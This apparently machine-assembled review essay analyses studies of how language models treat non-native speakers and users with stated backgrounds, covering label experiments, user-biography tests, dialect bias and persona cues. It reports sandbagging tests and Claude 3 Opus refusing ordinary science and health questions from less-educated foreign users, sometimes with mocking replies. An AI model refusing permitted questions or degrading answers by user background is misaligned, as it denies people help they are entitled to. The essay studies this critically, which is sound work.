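In the published paper, Reusens and colleagues trace the baseline errors to a different cause, ambiguity in the non-native speakers' texts. For example, less fluent phrasing could make the wrong option in a story seem plausible, and the models misinterpreted some of the questions. So in this experiment the writing mainly affected what the models understood, while adding the label mainly changed how they replied.

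How much a change in format or language matters depends on who is using the reply. A program that expects a single letter will fail if it gets a paragraph, and a company that writes a user's background into its system prompt could have this problem. A person might prefer Haiku's explanation to a bare letter. But a reply in Spanish wouldn't help most of the participants, and Sonnet's choice of language was unrelated to the writer's native language. Grading the same replies for meaning, in any language or format, would show how much of the effect remains.

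### Star ratings and longer writing

The gap without labels was reversed on the food reviews, where all five models were more accurate for non-native speakers, by 4.4 points on average. In an example from the published paper, a participant who had to write a four-star review wrote that a package of mixed vegetables "did not dissapoint", and GPT-4o gave it five stars. About 60% of GPT-4o's wrong ratings for native speakers were too high, compared with 50% for non-native speakers. The figure was about 70% for native speakers who had learned English in Western countries.

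True labels did not change the average gap on this task, which stayed at 4.4 points. For individual models, the gap changed by at most 3 points, widening for some and narrowing for others. This null result comes from only one task, which had a very simple answer format.

For the preprint's four writing tasks, the researchers measured how closely each reply matched a reference text, which the same model produced from the original example without a participant's wording. One measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that counts the word sequences two texts share. Across all the measures combined, every model's replies were significantly closer to the reference for non-native speakers. But the differences were tiny, and GPT-4o's BLEU score was 0.47 for both groups. For Sonnet and Qwen, two BLEU scores in the main text also differ by 0.02 from those in the appendix, a discrepancy as large as most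 of the differences between the groups.

The labels affected BLEU for both GPT models. GPT-3.5 scored 0.42 under the native label and 0.40 under the non-native label, and GPT-4o scored 0.47 and 0.45. These scores did not depend on whether the writer was actually a native speaker. The labels had not affected GPT-4o's results on the objective tasks, so this difference suggests that the model did process them.

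A reply can get a lower BLEU score without being worse. If a model switches to simpler words for a non-native speaker, its reply will share fewer word sequences with the reference even if it is just as good. The preprint's other measures for GPT-3.5 are consistent with this kind of change. Under the non-native label, its replies covered slightly less of the reference, but what they did contain matched it at least as well, which is the pattern shorter replies would produce.

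The published paper replaced these measures with the Llama judge described earlier. Without labels, the paper found no clear difference between the speaker groups, and adding true or false labels made no clear difference either. The judge is a better tool than word overlap because it doesn't lower a reply's score just for being different. But its fluency scale has only three steps, and a text with "few or no errors" gets the top score. Chat models rarely make many errors in English, so the scale leaves little room for a difference to appear.

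Reusens and colleagues suggest that longer texts and training for open-ended replies make the models more robust on the writing tasks. A simpler explanation may be that a news article or a paraphrase has no answer format to break, and broken formats were the main problem on the objective tasks. In that case, we would expect a null result on writing even if the label affects the model in the same way on every task.

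### Having the model guess first

In another experiment in the preprint, the researchers did not tell the model whether the writer was a native speaker. They first asked it to guess from the participant's text, then asked it in the same conversation to do the task "taking this information into account". If recognizing a non-native speaker leads a model to give worse answers, the gap should grow after the guess.

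The table shows accuracy on the objective tasks, again with native speakers first. The last column gives the number of correct guesses across all ten tasks, out of 4,264 texts by native speakers and 8,255 by non-native speakers.

| Model | No label | After guessing | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 / 81 | 80 / 77 | 350 / 3,080 |
| GPT-4o | 94 / 93 | 85 / 84 | 114 / 436 |
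| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 / 86 | 65 / 64 | 164 / 914 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87 / 87 | 63 / 62 | 87 / 304 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 / 82 | 69 / 69 | 95 / 152 |

The extra step lowered every model's accuracy. Mean accuracy fell by more than 14 points for each group of writers, while the mean gap between the groups grew only from 0.8 to 1.2 points. Only GPT-3.5's gap grew by more than a point. Haiku, Sonnet and Qwen had trouble giving a simple answer to the question about nativeness, and Qwen often refused to guess. The researchers think this confusion carried over into the tasks.

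GPT-4o guessed correctly for about 4% of the writers, and the researchers note that many of its other guesses were indecisive rather than wrong. In the study of student essays by Yang and colleagues, the same model almost always made a definite guess. The difference is probably due to length, since a ten-word fragment contains very little evidence. For texts this short, a stated label gives the model information it mostly wouldn't have stated on its own, though it could still have picked up some signs of the writer's background without mentioning them.

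The preprint claims in its abstract that answers to non-native speakers get worse when the model recognizes them as non-native. The results for correct guesses only weakly support this. Among writers whose status the model guessed correctly, GPT-3.5 was 3 points more accurate on the objective tasks for native speakers than for non-native speakers. The difference was at most 1 point for GPT-4o, Sonnet and Qwen, and Haiku was 19 points less accurate for native speakers.

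The comparison has the same problem as the essay study, because texts a model recognizes as non-native differ from the rest. Reusens and colleagues note that Haiku guessed that many of the non-native speakers whose texts worked well were native speakers. Leaving those texts out of the group of correct guesses changes the group's average, even if the guess has no effect on the model's answers. The experiment isn't in the published paper, and it adds little to the case for amplification.

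### From the preprint to the published paper

The preprint's abstract states that non-native speakers get worse answers when a model is told about their background, without limiting this to any kind of task. The published abstract limits the effect to the objective tasks, which is where the evidence is. The published paper also omits the preprint's significance tests.

The other large change is in the speaker groups. The preprint compares native with non-native speakers, and then compares Western native speakers with a combined group of non-Western native speakers and non-native speakers. Western native speakers are those who learned English from native speakers from countries such as the UK, the US, Australia or Canada. The published paper separates the three groups.

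Without labels, mean accuracy on the objective tasks was 86.6% for Western native speakers, 85.2% for non-native speakers and 84.9% for non-Western native speakers. These averages differ from the preprint's by slightly more than rounding can explain, so it is best not to mix the two sets. On the examples all three groups had worked on, non-native speakers and non-Western native speakers both averaged 84.9%. The baseline gap is therefore mostly an advantage for Western native speakers, and it was clearest in the two GPT models.

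People who grew up speaking English outside those Western countries are also native speakers, so a true disclosure would give them the favorable label. Yet the models performed no better on their texts than on those of non-native speakers. When Reusens and colleagues counted only non-native speakers at C1 or C2 level, the non-native group was more clearly ahead.

Few native speakers wrote the texts behind this comparison. The researchers divided the examples into ten sets. Two to five Western native speakers worked on each set, but eight sets had only one to three non-Western native speakers and the other two had none. One careful or careless writer could shift a group's average by as much as the differences between groups. The label effect doesn't depend on who wrote the texts in each group, because it compares runs of the same text.

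### How far the results carry

The main reason to be careful with these results is that the prompt includes a request to change behavior. Haiku may explain its choice because it is following that request, since extra explanation is a reasonable way to adapt to someone still learning the language. A plain statement of the user's background would probably have a smaller effect, but the researchers didn't test one.

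The prompt also doesn't name a native language, so when Sonnet stopped using English, it had no specified language to switch to and nearly always used Spanish. If the prompt had mentioned Dutch, Sonnet might have stayed in English, or it might have replied in Dutch, which would have been useful to some people but still counted as an error.

The participants' high English proficiency limits the text effect more than the label effect. Non-native speakers with better English got higher accuracy on the classification tasks, so a sample with more beginners would probably have had a larger baseline gap. Sonnet dropped 24 points under the non-native label on both native and non-native speakers' texts, so there is little reason to think the label effect would be very different for writers at B1. However, the study had only 14 non-native participants below C1, too few to confirm this.

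Zhou and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that models do worse for non-native speakers, but they fault such work for treating fluency as a single property and for relying on prompts that look like benchmark questions. Both criticisms are fair for the text effect, and the second also applies to the label effect, because when a task accepts only one letter or one word, any change in style is marked as an error. In an ordinary conversation, the same change might go unnoticed or even help.

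The models are more than two years old, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a repeat of the crossed-label experiment on newer ones. Zhou and colleagues tested recent open models, but without labels. *StabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much models' performance changes with a prompt's wording, comes closer in that it names languages. But it simulates non-native speakers by randomly drawing one of 18 languages, including Navajo, Korean and German, so it can't replace the comparison between real groups.

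Results from the five original models don't settle whether better models are less affected by the labels. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, and the labels didn't affect it on the objective tasks, which might suggest that better models aren't affected by them. But the labels affected Sonnet far more than Haiku, a smaller model from the same family, which suggests the opposite. Only one of the five models switched to Spanish, so this looks more like a quirk of that model than a general tendency.

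Repeating the experiment would be fairly easy, because Reusens and colleagues released their texts and code. A new version could add a plain statement of the user's background and a condition that names the native language, and it could grade replies for meaning as well as format. Until then, the 24-point drop describes only Claude 3 Sonnet under one instruction, and the evidence for a general effect is a change of about 2 points in two other models from 2024.

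## The same question asked with different user biographies

Reusens and colleagues told the models to respond as if to a non-native speaker. Other researchers only place a short biography of the user before a fixed question. This kind of test needs no participants and works with any existing set of questions, so it is much cheaper than collecting real people's writing.

The main study of this kind to include non-native speakers is by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. They found large drops in accuracy for one model, Claude 3 Opus, when the user was both foreign and poorly educated. For well-educated users, their results contain little evidence that being a non-native speaker matters.

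### How the experiment works

The method comes from a 2022 experiment by Perez, Ringer and colleagues in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. As Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe it, the biographies presented the user as "very educated" or "very uneducated", and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions about common misconceptions. Perez and colleagues were testing for what they called sandbagging, which here means endorsing misconceptions or giving false information when the user seems less educated. They did not test the effect of being a native speaker, their models were not publicly available, and they reported no results for questions asked without a biography.

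Poole-Dayan and colleagues added English proficiency, country of origin and a control without a biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. Their preprint appeared in June 2024 and the AAAI conference version in March 2026, with the same accuracy tables. All three models date from the first half of 2024.

The system prompt told the model to give one of the answer choices and nothing else. It did not mention the biography, so the model could ignore it. This is an advantage over the prompt Reusens and colleagues used.

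GPT-4 wrote most of the main biographies. The researchers asked it for a first-person paragraph about someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and for the non-native speakers they added "and speaks poor English". The preprint reproduces the four results:

- Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a PhD from Harvard.
- Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?"
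- Jimmy is from a small town in Texas and "didn't get much schoolin'".
- Alexei is from a small village in Russia and writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?"

The "non-native" biographies therefore describe people with weak English and are also written in weak English. None describes a highly proficient non-native speaker like the Dutch engineer at C2.

To compare countries, the researchers took real biographies of PhD students from university websites and changed the names, countries and institutions. They found no suitable biographies of less educated people, so they had GPT-4 adapt some.

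### Well-educated users

The most relevant comparison is between Dr. Williams and Dr. Patel, because both have doctorates. The researchers give these scores only in a chart, and they test each score against the control, not against each other. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, the drop was significant for Claude and Llama only at a looser threshold (p < 0.1) and was not significant for GPT-4.

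On TruthfulQA, Claude did worse with all four main biographies, including the one for Dr. Williams, than in the control. Some of its drop for Dr. Patel may therefore come from having any biography in the prompt, rather than from the user being a non-native speaker.

The closest comparison with published numbers is between American and Iranian users. For this test, the researchers wrote a more educated and a less educated version of each user, with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table gives accuracy in percent.

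| Model and questions | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
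| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Among the more educated users, the models were more accurate for the Iranian than for the American in five of the six rows. The difference was under 1 point except for Llama on SciQ, where it was almost 10. If the models were generally less accurate for educated non-native speakers, most of the differences should go the other way.

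The small differences in this table are probably noise. The researchers report running every experiment four times, but across all their tables, 43 of the 48 SciQ scores with a biography are whole tenths of a percent. A single run of 1,000 questions always produces whole tenths, while an average of four runs would do so only about a quarter of the time. If most of these scores come from one run, a difference of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance.

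The biographies adapted from real PhD students gave a different result for Claude. The researchers made a male and a female version of each, and the next table averages the two. It also includes the less educated users from the same three countries.

| Claude 3 Opus, accuracy (%) | No biography | American | Iranian | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA, more educated | 78.2 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 81.6 |
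| TruthfulQA, less educated | 78.2 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| SciQ, more educated | 95.6 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 95.5 |
| SciQ, less educated | 95.6 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 83.8 |

Claude was 5.6 points less accurate on TruthfulQA for the Iranian students than for the American ones, and 3 points less accurate on SciQ. But it was slightly more accurate for the Chinese students than for the Americans. A student in Shanghai is about as likely to be a non-native English speaker as a student in Tehran, so being a non-native speaker poorly explains the Iranian result. The mention of Iran itself or some other detail of the biography may have lowered Claude's accuracy. GPT-4 and Llama showed almost no significant differences between countries.

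Biographies of supposedly similar people can also give very different results. Llama scored 67.4% on SciQ for the educated American in the first table, but 89.1% and 90.2% for the two American PhD students. This gap of about 22 points is larger than any difference between nationalities among the educated users. It is also hard to reconcile with Poole-Dayan and colleagues' finding that the real and generated biographies did not differ systematically.

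### Less educated users

In the first table, Claude's accuracy for the less educated Iranian user was 12 points below the control on TruthfulQA and 26 points below on SciQ. Less education lowered accuracy by 11 and 25.5 points for the Iranian user, but by only about 2.5 points on each dataset for the American. Neither being less educated nor being Iranian had much effect alone.

The second set of biographies confirms this on SciQ, where Claude was again far less accurate for less educated users from Iran and China than for those from the United States. But on TruthfulQA, its accuracy was nearly the same for less educated users from all three countries. The large effect of the combination is therefore more reliable for science questions than for questions about misconceptions.

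The other two models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4 had no significant differences in the first table. With the second set, its SciQ accuracy was 2 to 3 points below the control for less educated users, but the drop was about the same for Americans, Iranians and Chinese. Llama's SciQ accuracy fell 12 to 15 points for the same users, again regardless of country. These drops could come from the stated education level or another feature of the biographies, but they aren't evidence of a penalty for non-native speakers.

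Llama did better on TruthfulQA with some biographies than without one. Its highest score in the first table, 50.1%, was for the less educated Iranian user, for whom Claude did worst.

Some accounts of the study leave out these mixed results. In the main comparison, GPT-4's drops on SciQ were not significant, but MIT News' *Study*, a February 2026 article, describes significant drops for less educated or non-native users across all three models and both datasets.

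### Refusals and mocking replies

Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.01% from less educated Americans and 3.61% when there was no biography. Among more educated users, it refused 3.77% of questions from foreigners and 3.32% from Americans, so here too being foreign seems to matter little unless the user is also less educated. GPT-4 refused at most 0.19% of questions in any condition, and Llama at most 1.95%.

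The extra refusals can explain much of Claude's lower accuracy. Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 points below the control for the five less educated Iranian and Chinese biographies with published scores. Its refusal rate rose by about 7 points for less educated foreign users, a group that also includes Alexei. If Claude would otherwise have answered the refused questions correctly, refusals account for up to roughly two thirds of the drop and wrong answers for the rest.

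Some refusals involved sensitive topics. One SciQ question was about which bombs release a much larger fraction of their energy as heat than conventional bombs. Without a biography, Claude correctly answered nuclear bombs. When the biography described a less educated Russian, Claude declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. In another reply, it refused to say when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with the interests in the biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may encourage a model to withhold an answer from someone the answer might mislead.

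The researchers also found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The MIT News article is clearer than the paper that this is a share of refusals, not of all replies. If the same share applies to less educated foreign users, about 5% of all their questions got such a reply. The denominator is still slightly uncertain because some of the preprint's examples aren't refusals, including one in mock-Russian English that correctly tells Alexei the answer is a bar graph.

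In other examples, Claude seems to have confused itself with the user. Asked about the amniotic egg, it said it had never heard of it. It described its schooling as practical and its expertise as car repair and whittling, which are details from Jimmy's biography. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, found that models often make this mistake. For example, when the prompt identified the user as a senior citizen, one model began its answer to a math problem with "Let's see, my dear."

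A user who gets a reply in fake broken English will probably feel mocked whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting how a model will treat other users. A first-person biography in heavy dialect, followed by a textbook question in standard English, looks more like the setup for a role-play than a normal request for help. A short note that the user is a non-native speaker would be less likely to suggest role-play.

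### Several differences at once

The larger problem is that the biographies differ in more than their English. Dr. Williams and Dr. Patel also have different names, countries, research fields and hobbies. Even a name can affect accuracy. When the researchers changed only the names of the PhD students, Claude averaged 79.5% accuracy on TruthfulQA for men and 77.4% for women, a difference they report as significant.

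The biographies also mix what the user states with what their writing reveals. Dr. Patel says her English is imperfect, and nearly every sentence she writes shows it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Claude would have reacted to the statement alone. The experiment measures a label effect only in the broad sense that the description of the user changes while the question stays the same.

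The preprint warns that the generated biographies exaggerate and that this "may exaggerate results", so the effect could be smaller for real users. The AAAI version instead reports no systematic differences between the generated and real biographies. This is only partly reassuring, because the real biographies all describe PhD students, while the largest drops were for less educated users, whose biographies were all created with GPT-4's help.

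A cleaner test would change only one sentence of the biography, for example, from "English is my first language" to "English is my second language". If accuracy still fell, neither dialect nor education could be the reason.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score but leave out much of what an assistant does. They don't test whether a model oversimplifies an explanation or writes a less persuasive draft for some users, which is one reason other researchers attach different student descriptions to the same essays and compare the feedback. The format also treats a refusal as final, whereas a real user who was refused an answer about ovulation could say that they do want one.

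The users described in the biographies don't write the questions, so if a non-native biography lowered performance by, say, 3 points, that wouldn't mean that disclosing a user's native language widens the gap between real speakers by 3 points.

### Irrelevant biographies can lower accuracy too

Vijjini and colleagues tested 31 user identities, based on traits such as religion, race, gender and age, by adding a short statement of each to the system prompt. Most identities lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on general knowledge and math questions compared with no identity. "Man" and "straight" were among the identities with the lowest accuracy in their categories, so a drop from a control without a biography doesn't by itself indicate bias against a disadvantaged group.

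In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) ran 514 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, for ten simulated users with different profiles and another ten with different chat histories. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without personal information. To isolate the effect of being a non-native speaker, researchers therefore need to compare a non-native speaker's biography with an otherwise identical native speaker's biography.

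*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful later experiment, which put one-line descriptions of the user before factual questions from five datasets and tested six models. Some descriptions were unrelated to the question. For instance, when a user described as a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied that the question did not seem related to the swimmer's background.

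With unrelated descriptions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell by an average of about 12 points across the five datasets. On trivia questions it fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, even though the system prompt told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. The same model lost 24 points under the non-native label in the experiment by Reusens and colleagues, but its accuracy evidently could also fall sharply for reasons unrelated to language.

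Claude 3 Opus belongs to the same family, and its refusals to Alexei resemble the reply to the swimmer. A villager who likes fishing is unlikely to ask about amniotic eggs, so some of the drop for less educated users may come from a mismatch between the person and the question. That mismatch would be smaller for a neuroscientist asking science questions. It can't explain everything, because the less educated American and Iranian in the first table got very different results from Claude.

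### Newer models

The other five models that Akpinar and colleagues tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 to 4 points on average when given unrelated descriptions. Some drops were larger, such as 9 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biomedical questions.

None of the descriptions specified a native language. The closest condition is reading level, which the researchers tested only on three Claude models. Claude 3 Sonnet's average accuracy over the five datasets was 3.3 points lower for the lowest reading level than for the highest. The gap was 1.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about the same for both levels. Reading level is an imperfect substitute for English proficiency, since the example of the lowest level is "a young student" and the example of the highest is a researcher.

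Irrelevant user profiles still affected some newer models. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy drops of up to 4.3% on math, commonsense and general knowledge questions. OpenAI's models were relatively robust, while Google's Gemini models were more likely to bring in irrelevant details from the profile.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with native and non-native biographies on models from 2025 or 2026. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by giving the same tasks to different simulated users. However, the assistant never sees the user's description and has to learn about them from their messages. This makes the conversations more realistic, but the results can't be used to measure the effect of a stated background.

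## Stating a background compared with showing it in one's writing

Dr. Patel's biography combines a statement about her English with a sample of it. Other researchers have tested the two separately, mostly for race and regional dialect. A statement is an explicit cue to someone's background, while dialect, errors, names and earlier messages are implicit cues, because the model has to infer the background from them.

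Studies seem to conflict on whether stating a background or showing it produces more bias. In a 2024 study, models described Black Americans favorably when the prompt named the group but unfavorably when it only included text in the group's dialect. In a 2025 study of German dialects, naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing it. The two studies named different things and gave the models different tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

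### Race named and race implied by dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4. They studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. For example, speakers can use an uninflected "be" for something that happens regularly.

The researchers put a tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. They had standard English translations of 2,019 tweets, so they could compare the adjectives for two texts with the same meaning. In a separate test, they asked the models explicitly about African Americans, without showing any dialect.

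The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* lists the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans and with African American English. GPT-4's adjectives for African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Its adjectives for people who wrote in the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

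Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback, but not GPT-3. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models associated with the named group scored 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The adjectives they associated with the dialect scored about −1 for both models. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers train models to avoid open racism but do nothing comparable about dialect.

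The results are evidence of prejudice against the dialect, not just against unusual text, because other dialects and text with random errors didn't produce the same stereotypes. They are weaker evidence about explicit and implicit cues in general, because the models described a group in one test and the writer of a particular tweet in the other. A model might avoid insulting a whole group while still judging an individual harshly. The models also weren't helping the person they described, so the results don't show whether that person would get worse answers.

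### Naming a German dialect and showing it

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) made the two conditions more alike. Each prompt presented two people, Writer A and Writer B. One used standard German, and the other used one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian or Low German. In the naming condition, the prompt gave only the variety each person wrote in, for example that one "writes in Alemannic German dialect". In the usage condition, it instead showed a passage from a dialect Wikipedia and a translation of that passage into standard German.

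The researchers tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They looked for six stereotypes: that dialect speakers are uneducated, careless, closed-minded, temperamental, rural and friendly. They considered only "friendly" positive.

In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. For education, five were words like "illiterate" and five were words like "scholarly". The bias score is:

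bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite − 1

If the dialect writer gets all five words meaning "uneducated" and the standard writer gets all five meaning "educated", the score is 5/5 + 5/5 − 1 = 1. Swapping one word from each writer lowers it to 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. The score is 0 if each writer gets an equal number of both kinds of words, and −1 if the stereotype is completely reversed.

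In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation, such as which writer to send to a job stall hiring psychiatrists and which to a stall hiring farmworkers. A choice scored 1 if it fit the stereotype and −1 if it went against it, and the bias score is the average.

| | Association task | Decision task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons of naming with usage (ten models, six traits) | 60 | 60 |
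| Statistically significant differences | 44 | 52 |
| Share of those with more bias from naming | 70% | 88% |

Naming the dialect produced significantly more bias in about half of the comparisons in the association task and about three quarters in the decision task. But dialect text alone often produced nearly as much. In the decision task, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 for education when the prompt named the dialect, which means it gave the dialect writer the job needing less education more than 96% of the time. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 when it saw only the text.

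In the association task, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 for education when the prompt named the dialect and 1.0 when it contained text in the dialect. This conflicts with the paper's statement that every model associated dialect speakers more strongly with a lack of education when the prompt named the dialect.

The design may raise bias scores in the naming condition. The model has to assign every adjective to one of the writers, and naming gives it no information about them except how they write. A Wikipedia passage gives it more information, and someone who writes encyclopedia articles in Bavarian may not seem uneducated. A higher score also doesn't always mean worse treatment, because recommending a house in the countryside to a dialect speaker or pairing them with a chatty coworker counts as bias.

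For native language, the larger limitation is that the model judges two people other than the user. This resembles a recruiter asking a model to compare applicants, not a Bavarian speaker asking for help with a tax form.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding that stating a background increases bias. Straattaal is a Dutch variety that developed in multicultural cities and borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and others. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, matched Straattaal and standard Dutch words with first names typical of people with or without a migration background. Telling the models which words were Straattaal and which names suggested a migration background raised the bias score by an average of 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1.

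Those statements also make the expected pattern easier to see, so the increase may partly reflect a better understanding of the task. When 40 Dutch speakers did a similar test, the labels made no difference, but their average score was already 0.84. In 100 of their 160 tests, they sorted every word according to the stereotype. The researchers think participants had noticed the two categories and sorted by them, which makes the test a poor measure of unconscious attitudes and raises the same doubt about the models' scores.

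### A stated identity and requests for the full prompt

In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Irti Haq and Belén Saldías tested whether the penalties that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found depend on users stating who they are. They had two fairly small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, respond to the user instead of judging someone else. The models wrote one sentence in response to each of 2,219 fragments from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of".

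With an explicit cue, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive and needed help. With an implicit cue, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English. The control was a plain instruction in standard English. The fragments were in standard English in every condition.

Qwen never refused, so the refusal results cover only Gemma. The table gives the share of Gemma's replies that the researchers counted as refusals.

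| What the user's prompt contained | Counted as refusals (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Stated Black identity | 28.9 |
| Stated White identity | 20.7 |
| Stated Singaporean identity | 18.8 |
| Standard English, no biography | 4.5 |
| African American English, no biography | 5.4 |
| Singaporean English, no biography | 0.8 |

After adjusting for differences between the fragments, Haq and Saldías estimate that stating a Black identity rather than a White one raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Stating a Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points.

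The word "refusal" is misleading here, because only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals. Most of the others were replies from Gemma like "please provide the full prompt", which is reasonable when the prompt is half a sentence. The stated White identity drew the most outright refusals (15, compared with 7 for the stated Black identity), but these numbers are too small to mean much.

Haq and Saldías count requests for clarification as refusals because the user doesn't get the sentence they asked for and has to send another message. The service was unequal because Gemma asked Black users to clarify more often than it asked White users, even though the fragments were the same for every user.

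The paper's comparison of explicit and implicit cues is less convincing. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect sharply lowers refusals, but they compare dialect prompts without a biography to standard English prompts with one. The fairer comparison is with the plain instruction, which also had no biography. African American English had a slightly higher refusal rate than that control, though the difference could easily be chance, and only Singaporean English had a lower one. Even the stated White identity raised the rate by about 16 points, so most of the increase with explicit cues comes from having a biography at all.

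Each condition also used only one instruction, so any result could depend on its wording. The low rate for Singaporean English might come from how clearly its instruction asks for a one-sentence answer. An experiment with many paraphrases of each instruction could test this.

Among the replies that completed the task, the differences were small. The researchers compared each reply with the Wikipedia sentence using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. Scores were typically around 0.88, and users with a stated Black or Singaporean identity scored 0.0084 and 0.0097 lower, respectively, than White users. Polite endings could account for some of that gap. For example, one of Gemma's replies to a Black user correctly described anarchism in Algeria and then added "Good luck with your sales work."

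Haq and Saldías warn that a stored profile could lower the quality of every later conversation. But it isn't clear that their experiment imitates one, because they describe the placement of the biography inconsistently. In the text, they say it is part of the system prompt, but in their table of prompts, the system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant" and the biography is with the user's instruction.

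### One persona signaled in six ways

If a result depends on one particular cue, it may not apply to users who reveal their background differently. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested this by signaling the same personas in six ways. Each persona had a single attribute, such as being Hispanic, female or 27 years old. The cues were:

- a statement of the attribute, in either the system prompt or the user's message
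- a name typical of the group, in either the system prompt or the user's message
- an earlier conversation with a chatbot, written by either a real person or a language model imitating one

Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, answered 1,666 questions from four datasets. The questions asked the models to give advice on matters such as health and salaries, judge whether medical claims were true, decide who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit, or write about political issues.

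The answers were similar overall, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, but these correlations mostly reflect differences between the questions. A well-paid job gets a high salary recommendation whatever the cue, so the correlation can be near 1 even if one cue favors men and another favors women.

The cue mattered much more for differences between groups. Across 24 combinations of a task and an attribute, a statement in the user's message produced statistically significant differences between personas in 20, a real person's earlier conversation in 9, and a name in the system prompt in only 1.

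When told a user's age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users. They also told older users to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often, even though doctors had checked that the right answer didn't depend on age. These differences disappeared when the models had to infer the user's age.

Which groups got different answers also depended on the cue. Real conversations produced significant differences in nine combinations, but another cue produced the same differences in only two of them. On the Reddit disputes and the political writing, stating a persona's race reversed the pattern that earlier conversations had produced between Black and White personas.

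Weeber and colleagues conclude that testing with very explicit cues may overestimate how much models adapt to users in practice. That seems right for people who never mention their age or race. But someone who mentions either, or whose profile includes it, gives the model an explicit cue, so the larger effects are relevant to them.

The results for real conversations are less certain because there were only five per persona and the researchers didn't control the topics. A difference between two groups could come from what those few people happened to discuss.

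Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, provide much better evidence about conversations. They added questions asking for advice to the end of more than 34,000 real conversations and found statistically significant but small differences between the groups' answers. Where recommended salaries differed, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360, while the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's background did. For example, people who had asked about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations than people who had asked about job searches.

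### Why different cues give different results

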